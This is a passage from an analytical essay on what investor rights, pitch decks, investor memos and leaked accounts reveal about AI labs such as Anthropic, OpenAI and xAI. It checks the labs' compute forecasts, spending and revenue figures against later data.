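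It is uncertain how much the stake helped him do this. A commenter in the forum discussion *Elon Musk interested in AI safety* wondered whether the two companies told investors things they kept from others. If Musk had rights like those in the NVCA template, he could have followed DeepMind's spending and plans, but the company could have kept its research from him. He may have learned more by talking to the founders, who had reason to keep a wealthy backer interested.

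A decade later, Musk and his own AI company, xAI, accused OpenAI of making investors in its October 2024 round promise not to fund competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied this in a sworn statement, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes. Altman said OpenAI had instead warned certain investors who would have continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made "non-passive investments" in its competitors. He said they could invest in OpenAI either way.

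The court refused to order OpenAI to stop, but did not decide whose account was true. xAI relied on three newspaper articles and had no statement from an investor. Its finance chief said that one venture capital investor had turned xAI down because of OpenAI's condition. The court disregarded this evidence because xAI submitted it too late, and added that the evidence would not have changed the result. xAI did not dispute that it had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors.

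Altman called the restriction standard in the industry. The NVCA template partly supports this, because a fund that can appoint a director at a rival may count as a competitor and lose its right to see the company's accounts. But large funds usually expect an exemption, so OpenAI may have been stricter than most companies could be.

OpenAI had considered asking investors for more. In October 2022, Altman wrote to Brockman that OpenAI had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors, which he said very few companies ever get to do. The message, published in TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, is consistent with his sworn statement about a round two years later, but it suggests that OpenAI saw an advantage in keeping investors away from its rivals beyond protecting its secrets.

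The sworn statement also shows that only some of OpenAI's investors had continuing access to confidential information, so two investors in the same round could know very different amounts about the company. Those with access stood to lose it if they took a larger role at a rival.

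## Pitch decks and investor memos

Labs also write documents for investors that no contract requires. A pitch deck is a set of slides a company uses to ask for money. The company may show it to dozens of firms that never invest, so decks leak fairly easily. An investor memo goes to people who already own shares, usually to reassure them or to interest them in buying more. In both documents, the company chooses which facts to include and wants to impress the reader.

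Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck and OpenAI's April 2026 memo to investors contained forecasts specific enough to compare with what happened later.

### Anthropic's plan for "Claude-Next"

In April 2023, a month after Anthropic released its first chatbot, Claude, TechCrunch obtained the deck for the company's Series C. According to AIwire's summary of TechCrunch's report, *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), Anthropic wanted to raise $300 million, half of which it had already raised from a "confidential investor", at a valuation of $4.1 billion. It hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years.

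The main item in the plan was a model with the working name "Claude-Next". Anthropic wrote that it would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day and would require spending $1 billion over 18 months. Training it would take on the order of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure compute, on clusters of "tens of thousands of GPUs", the chips that do the arithmetic. Anthropic called the model a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", referring to constitutional AI, its method of training a model to criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles.

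Anthropic expected such models to "begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also believed that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

### Checking the numbers

"Ten times more capable" has no unit. A reader of Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which reproduced part of TechCrunch's report, asked, "How does one quantify AI, exactly?" Anthropic can't have meant test scores in general, because no model can score ten times as high as one that already gets more than 10% of the answers right. It could have meant ten times the compute, but ten times that of GPT-4, the strongest model on sale at the time, would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or twenty times the figure in the deck. The phrase is too vague to turn out false, like the claim to be the world's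 best ulcer doctor in Grossman's example.

TechCrunch misleadingly described the deck's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP as several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above even the biggest existing models. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which came out about three weeks before the leak, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so Claude-Next would have needed about half as much compute as a model already on sale. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's figure, so the reporters could not look it up. But even if Anthropic wrote the deck before GPT-4 came out, 10²⁵ FLOP was only about three times what Google had used for Minerva, a model from June 2022.

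Anthropic never released a model called Claude-Next. Counting from the leak, the 18 months ended in October 2024, and two models released by then are plausible candidates for the model Anthropic had described.

| Model | Company | Released | Months after the leak | Epoch AI's compute estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Before it | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 11 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
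| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 14 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 22 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 25 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) |

Both 2024 models fit the deck's schedule and compute figure. The compute estimates are rough because Epoch AI inferred them from the models' test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would still leave both models on the order of 10²⁵.

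Neither was obviously ten times better than GPT-4. Users who compared the published scores in March 2024 found Claude 3 roughly level with GPT-4 on most tests and behind one of GPT-4's later versions. If "ten times" meant ten times GPT-4's compute, Claude Opus 4 came close, but about seven months late. By then, xAI had already gone well past that level.

The $1 billion is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip at the time, can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this speed, 10²⁵ operations would take about 22 million chip-hours, so 20,000 chips would finish in under seven weeks. If each chip-hour cost $2, the run would cost about $45 million. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train".

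The remaining $950 million or so would have had to cover other expenses, such as staff, experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Anthropic may also have been planning larger models than the one it described. The $1 billion was therefore probably closer to a budget for the whole company than to the price of one model, although newspapers reported it as the cost of Claude-Next. It was also more than the $704 million Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds.

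Anthropic was right that it could raise the money. It closed its Series C with $450 million in May 2023, and in September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. A reader could have predicted Anthropic's 2024 models quite well by ignoring the adjectives in the April 2023 pitch deck and using only the date and the compute figure.

### Has anyone caught up?

Anthropic's claim about catching up was about the "cycles" after the 2025 and 2026 models, so December 2026 is early to judge it. Whether the claim has held so far depends on who counts as "anyone".

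The claim is partly right if it refers to new entrants. The strongest models on sale in December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which were training large models when the deck leaked. The most serious American newcomer has been xAI, which Elon Musk announced three months after the leak. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3 as the first model that probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a newcomer needed less than two years to carry out what was then the largest known training run.

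That did not keep xAI ahead. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, agreed in May to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX was also training a new model, Grok 5, at the time, but if its own models had had enough customers, it would probably have had a better use for those chips.

But Chinese developers offer downloadable models that are some months behind the best American ones, so the established labs are not literally "too far ahead." The cost of compute and the difficulty of winning customers could explain why no newcomer has joined the top three, even if the technology is within reach.

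If "anyone" includes existing rivals, the claim has failed so far. Anthropic itself was once behind, but by May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was describing OpenAI as the company "playing catch-up". Anthropic doesn't seem to regard its own position as safe either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's prospectus as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Companies have legal reasons to sound gloomy in a prospectus, but Anthropic still sounds much less confident than it did in 2023.

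The old claim could most plausibly come true if a lab's models speed up its own research. A small lead could then grow with each new model, whereas in ordinary competition rivals can catch up by copying ideas and hiring away staff.

### What was Anthropic trying to do?

The deck started an argument about Anthropic's intentions. The company's founders had left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, and Amodei had said in a podcast interview that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than those of other organizations. Critics in online AI safety discussions thought the deck described that kind of race.

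The argument resumed in March 2024, when Anthropic presented Claude 3 as better than its competitors' models. Several people, reportedly including an early investor, had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but would not release any that meaningfully advanced the state of the art. The critics concluded that he had misled either these people or the investors who received the deck.

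Some defenders regarded the deck as ordinary sales language, since start-ups routinely exaggerate to investors. Others argued that the two accounts were compatible, because a lab can be far ahead of newcomers while staying level with OpenAI, and can have a better model than it releases. One of Anthropic's engineers said in 2023 that the company had built a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, and had held it back. An employee added that Anthropic had never promised to stay behind, and that its published safety policy tied the pace of development to its safety measures, not to what competitors did.

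The wording partly supports the defenders. Anthropic wrote about "companies" being too far ahead, and the plural suggests it imagined a small group of leaders that outsiders could no longer join. But its plan required it to belong to that group, which meant training some of the best models by 2025. That is hard to reconcile with a policy of staying behind competitors, but easier to reconcile with a policy of building powerful models and releasing them late. Critics also doubted that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor.

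On this point the deck was better evidence than the private assurances. It included a budget and a training scale, and Anthropic later trained models of about that scale.

### OpenAI's case for its computing lead

Three years later, it was OpenAI that had a rival to worry about. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, which was more powerful than its earlier models, and both companies were preparing to go public. On April 8, 2026, OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* gives the fullest account of the memo.

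In a memo to investors, OpenAI put its own computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. It had identified more than 8 gigawatts of further capacity and was planning for 30 by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would reach 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. Bloomberg also saw the memo, and Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* reports that OpenAI expected its own capacity to be in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts in 2027.

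OpenAI argued that capacity builds on itself. "Each new generation of infrastructure lets us train more capable models," it wrote in a passage that Quartz quoted. In its account, better models and hardware lower costs, which pays for better products, and those bring in customers and revenue for the next round of building. Amodei had criticized unnamed competitors for spending recklessly, and OpenAI replied that his caution now looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive".

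OpenAI also suggested, citing the technology analyst Ben Thompson, that Anthropic might have offered Mythos only to selected partners because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone. Anthropic's own explanation, according to Fortune (2026), was that hackers could misuse the model and that a wider release had to wait for better safeguards.

Both explanations may be true. By the end of May, Anthropic was promising a wide release within weeks, just as the chips it was renting from SpaceX were becoming available. The timing fits a shortage of capacity and a wait for safeguards to be finished equally well. OpenAI's memo adds little evidence either way, because OpenAI was repeating an outsider's theory about a competitor.

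### What Anthropic could learn from the memo

To persuade investors that its compute lead over Anthropic would last, OpenAI had to give figures for what it had built and what it planned to build. Those figures were also useful to Anthropic.

Anthropic could work out the pace of OpenAI's plan. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If "low double digits" meant 11 gigawatts in 2027, capacity would grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year until then, and by about 1.4 a year afterward to reach 30 gigawatts in 2030. Most of the relative growth would come in the first two years, when a competitor would have the least time to respond.

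A rival competing for the same sites and chips could also see how much of the plan was uncertain. Kim's source said that OpenAI had identified 8 gigawatts and had "line of sight" on another 14. That leaves about 8 of the 30 unaccounted for, and neither identifying capacity nor having "line of sight" on it necessarily means having a signed contract.

OpenAI's estimates of Anthropic's capacity also revealed how well informed OpenAI was, but only to Anthropic, because only Anthropic knew the true figures.

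In the reported passages, OpenAI did not explain how it would divide capacity between training and serving customers. It emphasized making its tools available to "hundreds of millions of people", so much of the new capacity may have been for ordinary use. Gigawatts are also a loose measure of computing power, since newer chips do more operations with the same electricity.

The leak may not have bothered OpenAI. Bloomberg had the story within a day, and a company that sends investors a comparison that makes a rival look bad can expect it to reach the press. Publicity could have made customers doubt Anthropic's reliability and investors doubt its coming share sale.

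### Checking OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI called its growth "materially ahead and widening". By its own figures, its lead over Anthropic in computing capacity would grow from 0.5 gigawatts in 2025 to about 3 or 4 in 2027, assuming OpenAI reaches 11 gigawatts. But the ratio would hardly change, because OpenAI had 1.4 times Anthropic's capacity in 2025 and would have between 1.4 and 1.6 times in 2027. The ratio matters more for comparing models, since each similar improvement in a model has typically required multiplying its training compute rather than adding a fixed amount.

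Later evidence suggests that OpenAI underestimated Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed projections by Measured AI, a newsletter about data center construction.

| Year | OpenAI, from its memo (GW) | Anthropic, from OpenAI's memo (GW) | Anthropic, projected in October 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2026 | Not reported | 3 to 4 | 5 |
| 2027 | Low double digits | 7 to 8 | 9.5 |
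| 2028 | Not reported | Not reported | Over 15 |
| 2030 | 30 | Not reported | Not reported |

The newer projections are about 25% above the top of OpenAI's range for 2026 and 19% above it for 2027. Again assuming 11 gigawatts for OpenAI, Anthropic would narrow OpenAI's advantage to a factor of about 1.2 if it had 9.5 gigawatts in 2027. The figures for 2025 match, but this isn't independent confirmation because the newsletter could have taken its number from the leaked memo. 22V Research (2026) put Anthropic at 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026, more than OpenAI reported for itself.

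Some of the difference comes from deals that Anthropic announced after the memo. Anthropic expected one of them, with Amazon, to provide nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. The SpaceX agreement gave it access to existing data centers, so its capacity could grow within weeks instead of years, although either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Forkast listed another 2 gigawatts of chips from AMD, starting in the first half of 2027.

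OpenAI had less excuse for missing the deal with Google and Broadcom. Anthropic (2026) had announced it two days before the memo, describing it as "multiple gigawatts" starting in 2027, and press reports put it at about 3.5 gigawatts. The deal then grew, and 22V Research concluded from Broadcom's September earnings call that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. It expected Anthropic to have more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade, which would match OpenAI's target.

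The projections for both companies could still be too high. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September that the largest data center projects were running late and that both labs were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to fill the gap. A lab would need at least 34 such sites to get one gigawatt.

OpenAI seems to have raised its planned spending on compute. In February, it told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put the figure 43% higher, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says 856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan cautioned that the July total also covered infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

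Comparisons in dollars have shifted too. In September, Parekh compared $517 billion of compute deals for Anthropic with $750 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's prospectus appeared a month later, and readers added up its commitments differently. Forlini (2026) put the total at up to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had passed OpenAI's September total.

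OpenAI may also have been less united about its spending in April than the memo implied. There were reports of friction between Altman and Friar over compute, though the two called the reports "ridiculous" in a joint statement later that month, according to PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026).

### The warnings in OpenAI's March document

A few weeks before the memo, OpenAI had given investors a much more cautious account of its compute. During the round that closed on March 31, it sent prospective investors a prospectus-like financial document with sections on risks. CNBC saw the document, and Reuters relayed its report. In it, OpenAI warned that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", and that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership or if OpenAI failed to find enough other partners.

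An OpenAI spokesperson called this a standard legal risk factor. Companies include such warnings partly because an investor who loses money will find it harder to claim that the company hid a danger it had disclosed. They therefore tend to list anything that might go wrong, without estimating how likely it is.

Still, the warning in the March document identified the supplier that much of OpenAI's compute depended on. The reported passages of the April memo, in which OpenAI presented compute as its great strength, left this out. Both documents could be accurate, but a company emphasizes how much capacity it will have when selling its prospects and how it could lose that capacity when guarding against lawsuits, so an outsider learns more from reading the two together.

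### Which kinds of progress the documents revealed

These documents revealed most about the companies' plans. Anthropic's deck gave a schedule for its next large model, and OpenAI's memo gave a target for 2030 and an earlier milestone. Investors want such dates because plans are hard to value without them. But plans can change quickly. Anthropic's expected capacity for 2027 grew considerably within six months of the memo.

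OpenAI's memo was unusually informative about compute because it included capacity that the company already had. Outsiders could calculate a growth rate from the memo's three past values, which they could not do from a total such as $600 billion.

Anthropic's deck is the only one of these documents known to have described an unreleased model in any technical detail. That detail covered what Anthropic would put into the model, and the only claim about the result was that it would be "ten times more capable". By 2026, OpenAI was giving investors company-wide figures in gigawatts, which can't be used to work out the size of a single training run. Investors could not have told from such a memo whether a lab's model in training was exceptional or ordinary.

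The documents added almost nothing about models already on sale and little about commercial demand. Anthropic's deck named more than a dozen industries the company hoped to enter. OpenAI's memo cited rising demand as a reason to build, but the reported passages did not quantify it. The July presentation, however, included a revenue forecast of $350 billion in 2030, compared with roughly $36 billion in 2026.

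## Leaked accounts and forecasts

Unlike a pitch deck or an investor memo, a company's annual accounts must follow accounting rules and are checked by an outside auditor. Outsiders rarely see a private lab's audited accounts. But in June 2026, Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published figures from OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025, which the *Financial Times* verified.

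| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70bn | $13.07bn | 3.5 times |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65bn | $7.50bn | 2.8 times |
| Research and development | $7.81bn | $19.18bn | 2.5 times |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11bn | $5.73bn | 5.2 times |
| General and administrative | $0.91bn | $1.57bn | 1.7 times |
| Total costs | $12.48bn | $34.0bn | 2.7 times |
| Operating loss | $8.78bn | $20.92bn | 2.4 times |
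| Net loss, including other owners' share | $8.84bn | $60.35bn | 6.8 times |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | $5.09bn | $38.53bn | 7.6 times |

Cost of revenue is mainly what OpenAI spends to run its models for customers. It fell from 72 cents per dollar of revenue to 57 cents, so either the models became cheaper to run or customers paid more for the same computing. In both years, the company spent more on research and development than it received in revenue.

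OpenAI's leaked accounts showed how much it paid Microsoft and for what, which is much more useful for estimating compute than the totals are. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was reluctant to judge accounts she had not seen herself. She thought they only confirmed that OpenAI was burning through a lot of money, which is fair for the totals.

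### Why the net loss was so large

An operating loss is the amount by which a business's running costs exceed its revenue. A net loss also includes interest and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes. In 2025, OpenAI recorded a $41.55 billion loss because certain investors' claims on the company, which could turn into shares, rose in value. Accounting rules treat such an increase as a loss, even though the company pays nothing. This loss was large because investors thought OpenAI was worth more, not because its business had gone badly.

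Adding this charge to the operating loss gives $62.47 billion. Interest income and other items reduced the total to $60.35 billion. OpenAI then assigned $21.82 billion of the loss to other owners with stakes in parts of the group, which left $38.53 billion.

The nearly eightfold increase in Zitron's headline comes mostly from this accounting. The operating loss grew by a factor of 2.4, more slowly than revenue. Even the operating loss overstates the cash OpenAI used, because it includes employees' pay in shares. People familiar with the accounts put the cash it burned in 2025 at about $8 billion, which excludes both that pay and computing credits from Microsoft.

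Anthropic's accounts contain a similar charge. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Its operating loss was $693 million.

### From dollars to compute

OpenAI recorded $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft in 2025, including $10.59 billion as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. The rest was marketing and administration. Zitron thought the research payments were most likely for training models. If both of the larger sums were for computing, about 64% of that money went to research and 36% to serving customers. The reported parts of OpenAI's April 2026 memo don't include this split.

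The research payments can be converted into a rough amount of compute:

operations = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × operations per second × share of top speed achieved

At $2.50 per chip-hour, $10.59 billion buys about 4.2 billion chip-hours, enough to run 480,000 chips for a year. If each chip averages 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. This is roughly 300 times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4.

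The number of chips is plausible. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, together they would use nearly 0.7 of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for 2025.

The number of operations is less certain. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used prices from $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and assumed that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining, and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Their figures are for a chip with slower memory and connections than the standard American version, so 40% is optimistic but possible for OpenAI.

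| Assumption | Price per chip-hour | Share of top speed | Operations | Multiple of GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap chips, used well | $1.50 | 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 480 |
| Main example | $2.50 | 40% | 6.1 × 10²⁷ | 290 |
| Expensive chips, used less well | $3.00 | 15% | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 90 |
| Expensive chips, inefficient reinforcement learning | $3.00 | 5% | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 30 |

These multiples are upper bounds for a single model trained with that money, because OpenAI had to pay for a year of experiments, several released models and any failed or unreleased ones out of the same sum. OpenAI may also have rented research compute from other companies, but even its whole research budget of $19.18 billion, which includes salaries, would buy only about 530 times GPT-4's training compute under the main example's assumptions.

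### How much goes into the final model

Epoch AI used an earlier leak to estimate how much of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, which produce the versions of models that a lab releases. In documents shared with investors in September 2024, OpenAI put that year's spending at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference, or running models for users. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, but had spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which made the full research cost $2 billion and the total for training and research $5 billion.

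These figures included a projection for the last quarter, but they are consistent with the audited accounts that leaked later. In those accounts, OpenAI's research and development cost $7.81 billion in 2024, which leaves $2.8 billion for salaries and other expenses. Its cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, which is more than the $1.8 billion for inference.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025. The total was about $500 million, or 9.6% of research compute. The largest of these models was probably GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thought OpenAI had trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. The lowest figures and a price of $1.50 per chip-hour give a cost of $130 million, while the highest figures and a price of $3 give $1.2 billion. Neither extreme is likely, but the 9.6% could easily be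 off by a factor of two.

Most of the other 90% went to experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI did not release. If a lab trained an exceptional model and kept it for internal use, the cost would be in this part of the budget, and an investor who saw only the total could not tell it from the cost of failed experiments.

Denain and Wu found that final training runs also took a minority of research compute at two Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%). They had expected higher shares at companies behind the frontier, because those companies can copy what has worked for others and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that idea better than Z.ai, but three companies are too few to confirm or reject it.

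If OpenAI had put 9.6% of its 2025 research payments to Microsoft into final training runs, it would have spent about $1 billion on them. Under the main example's assumptions, that would buy a total of about 28 times GPT-4's training compute for all the models it released that year.

Even this leaked budget could be a poor guide to the size of the next model. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion to $9 billion that year. A larger run would have taken longer, and OpenAI probably felt it could not spare the time with competitors so close.

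OpenAI's larger budget did not keep it ahead, either. According to leaked figures that Epoch AI used, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. OpenAI paid Microsoft alone 2.6 times as much for research, yet by spring 2026 Anthropic's rivals seemed to be catching up with Anthropic. The two companies may have paid different prices for computing, but the difference was probably too small to explain this. Anthropic has since increased its spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put its compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as OpenAI paid Microsoft for research in all of 2025.

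### How accurate were the leaks?

Anthropic's prospectus made it possible to check several leaks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's revenue as $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.555 billion in the second quarter, which leaves $4.731 billion for the first quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion. These interim figures were unaudited, but they are much more reliable than a leak because a company can be sued over errors in a prospectus.

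| What leaked | Leaked figure | Later figure | Difference from leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8bn | $4.73bn | −1% |
| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026, preliminary | Above $11.5bn | $11.56bn | Under 1% |
| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026, forecast | $10.9bn | $11.56bn | +6% |
| Anthropic's revenue, all of 2026, forecast | Up to $18bn | $33.2bn in nine months | At least +85% |
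| OpenAI's revenue, 2025, forecast in 2024 | $11.6bn | $13.07bn | +13% |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025, forecast in mid-2025 | $13bn | $13.07bn | +1% |
| OpenAI's spending, 2025, forecast in mid-2025 | $22bn | $34bn | +55% |

The leaks about past revenue were accurate. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, reported the correct first-quarter figure in early June, almost five months before Anthropic published its prospectus. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) used documents for prospective investors to report in August, also correctly, that second-quarter revenue had grown at least 14-fold in a year.

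Revenue forecasts were less accurate, especially those for later years, and all were too low. The largest miss was Anthropic's forecast for 2026. The Information reported that Anthropic expected sales to quadruple to as much as $18 billion, 20% more than it had forecast the previous summer. It passed that sum in July. It also forecast $55 billion for 2027, but its third-quarter revenue was already equivalent to $68 billion a year.

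Anthropic may have given investors a cautious forecast in order to beat it. According to Analytics Drift, Amodei said at a conference in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year and had grown at an 80-fold pace in the first quarter. That plan is well above the fourfold growth in the forecast, although he may have been describing usage instead of revenue. But the 80-fold pace seems to have surprised the company as well.

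Leaked figures for costs and profits are harder to check because companies define them in different ways. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) described documents in which OpenAI expected to spend $22 billion and lose $9 billion in 2025. Its audited operating loss was more than twice the forecast loss. But the forecast is close to the $8 billion of cash that OpenAI reportedly burned, so the documents may have left out pay in shares and other costs that did not use cash. If so, the forecast was quite accurate, and the operating loss is the wrong figure to compare it with.

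Anthropic's profit forecast presents the same difficulty. A leaked projection put its second-quarter operating profit at $559 million before deducting the cost of pay in shares. Rijo gave the actual operating profit as $974 million, but that is after deducting it. Anthropic's adjusted profit margin of 19% is more comparable with the forecast, and it works out to a profit of about $2.2 billion, or four times the forecast. Revenue exceeded its forecast by only about $0.7 billion, so costs excluding pay in shares must have been about $1 billion lower than Anthropic had expected.

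### Two figures for the same month

OpenAI gave investors two figures for its annualized revenue in September 2026, first nearly $70 billion and later almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

The difference came mainly from how OpenAI counted sales through cloud companies. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave the example of a customer who pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, under which the correct method depends on who controls the service before the customer gets it. Investors had asked for a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI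 raised its figure to what it would have been under Anthropic's method.

The adjustment is surprisingly large. Anthropic pays cloud companies about 16% of what it earns through them. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16%, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion of partner sales, which is more than the whole $70 billion. Even if every sale went through a partner, the partners would have to keep at least 29% to produce that gap.

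A likely reason is that Microsoft sells OpenAI's models under license, through its own cloud and in products such as Copilot. OpenAI may receive only a small part of what those customers pay. Counting all of it as OpenAI's revenue is reasonable for measuring use of its models, but greatly overstates the money OpenAI has to spend on new ones.

The same adjustment matters much less for Anthropic. Nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so removing the cloud companies' 16% share of those sales would lower its third-quarter revenue by about 8%, from $17 billion to $15.6 billion.

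Anthropic was ahead in the second quarter by either method. OpenAI reported $6.7 billion, and raising that by 40%, the difference between the two methods in September, gives $9.4 billion, well below Anthropic's $11.6 billion. OpenAI's September figure was $70 billion a year by one method, slightly above Anthropic's third-quarter average of $68 billion a year, and $50 billion by the other, far below it. Anthropic was still growing, so its September figure was probably higher than its average for the quarter.

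Annualized revenue can also mislead even when a company counts all of its sales correctly. OpenAI said it had reached $20 billion of annualized revenue in 2025, and Gizmodo suspected "funky business math" because the audited figure was $13.07 billion. The two figures are compatible because a company that earns $1.67 billion in December has an annualized revenue of $20 billion, even if it earned much less in January.

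### What sales say about models

Investors follow these figures partly because they expect better models to sell better. OpenAI's 2026 sales provide some evidence for this. After it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its monthly revenue rose from an average of $2.2 billion in the second quarter to about $4.2 billion by September.

Growth then stopped. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualized revenue was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below what OpenAI had expected internally. The *Journal* blamed this at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. One early tester "genuinely hated" some aspects of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised its ability to operate a computer.

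This explanation is incomplete because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, after sales had already been flat in October. Forlini also mentioned competition from Google's Neon model and Amazon's Ergo, but Neon came out in late November and Ergo in December. Anthropic's success with business customers better explains the whole period because it began much earlier.

GPT-6.2 may not be a weak model, since its Astra version seems to have ranked in the top two on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November, alongside Anthropic's Fable 5.2. A model can do well on tests and still annoy its daily users. Sales depend on both capability and user experience, so they measure how useful customers find a model more than how capable it is.

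OpenAI told *Fortune* that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. That quarter ended before the flat period began, so the doubling does not contradict the *Journal*'s report. OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates annualized revenue. If it multiplies revenue from a single month or day, a temporary dip at the end of November could hide some growth.

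Price changes can also cause revenue to diverge from model quality. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts had reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. A technical improvement that makes a model cheaper to run may lead a lab to lower its prices and report slower growth.

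Some revenue is weak evidence of what ordinary customers think. SoftBank and Microsoft, both investors in OpenAI, together paid it $1.17 billion in 2025, about 9% of its revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a decision by one of them could noticeably change the total. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

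Revenue is least informative about a lab's best model when that model is not on general sale. In April 2026, Anthropic was offering Mythos only to selected partners. The company's revenue still grew by 144% that quarter, and most of that growth must have come from customers using weaker models.

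## What a valuation and its conditions say

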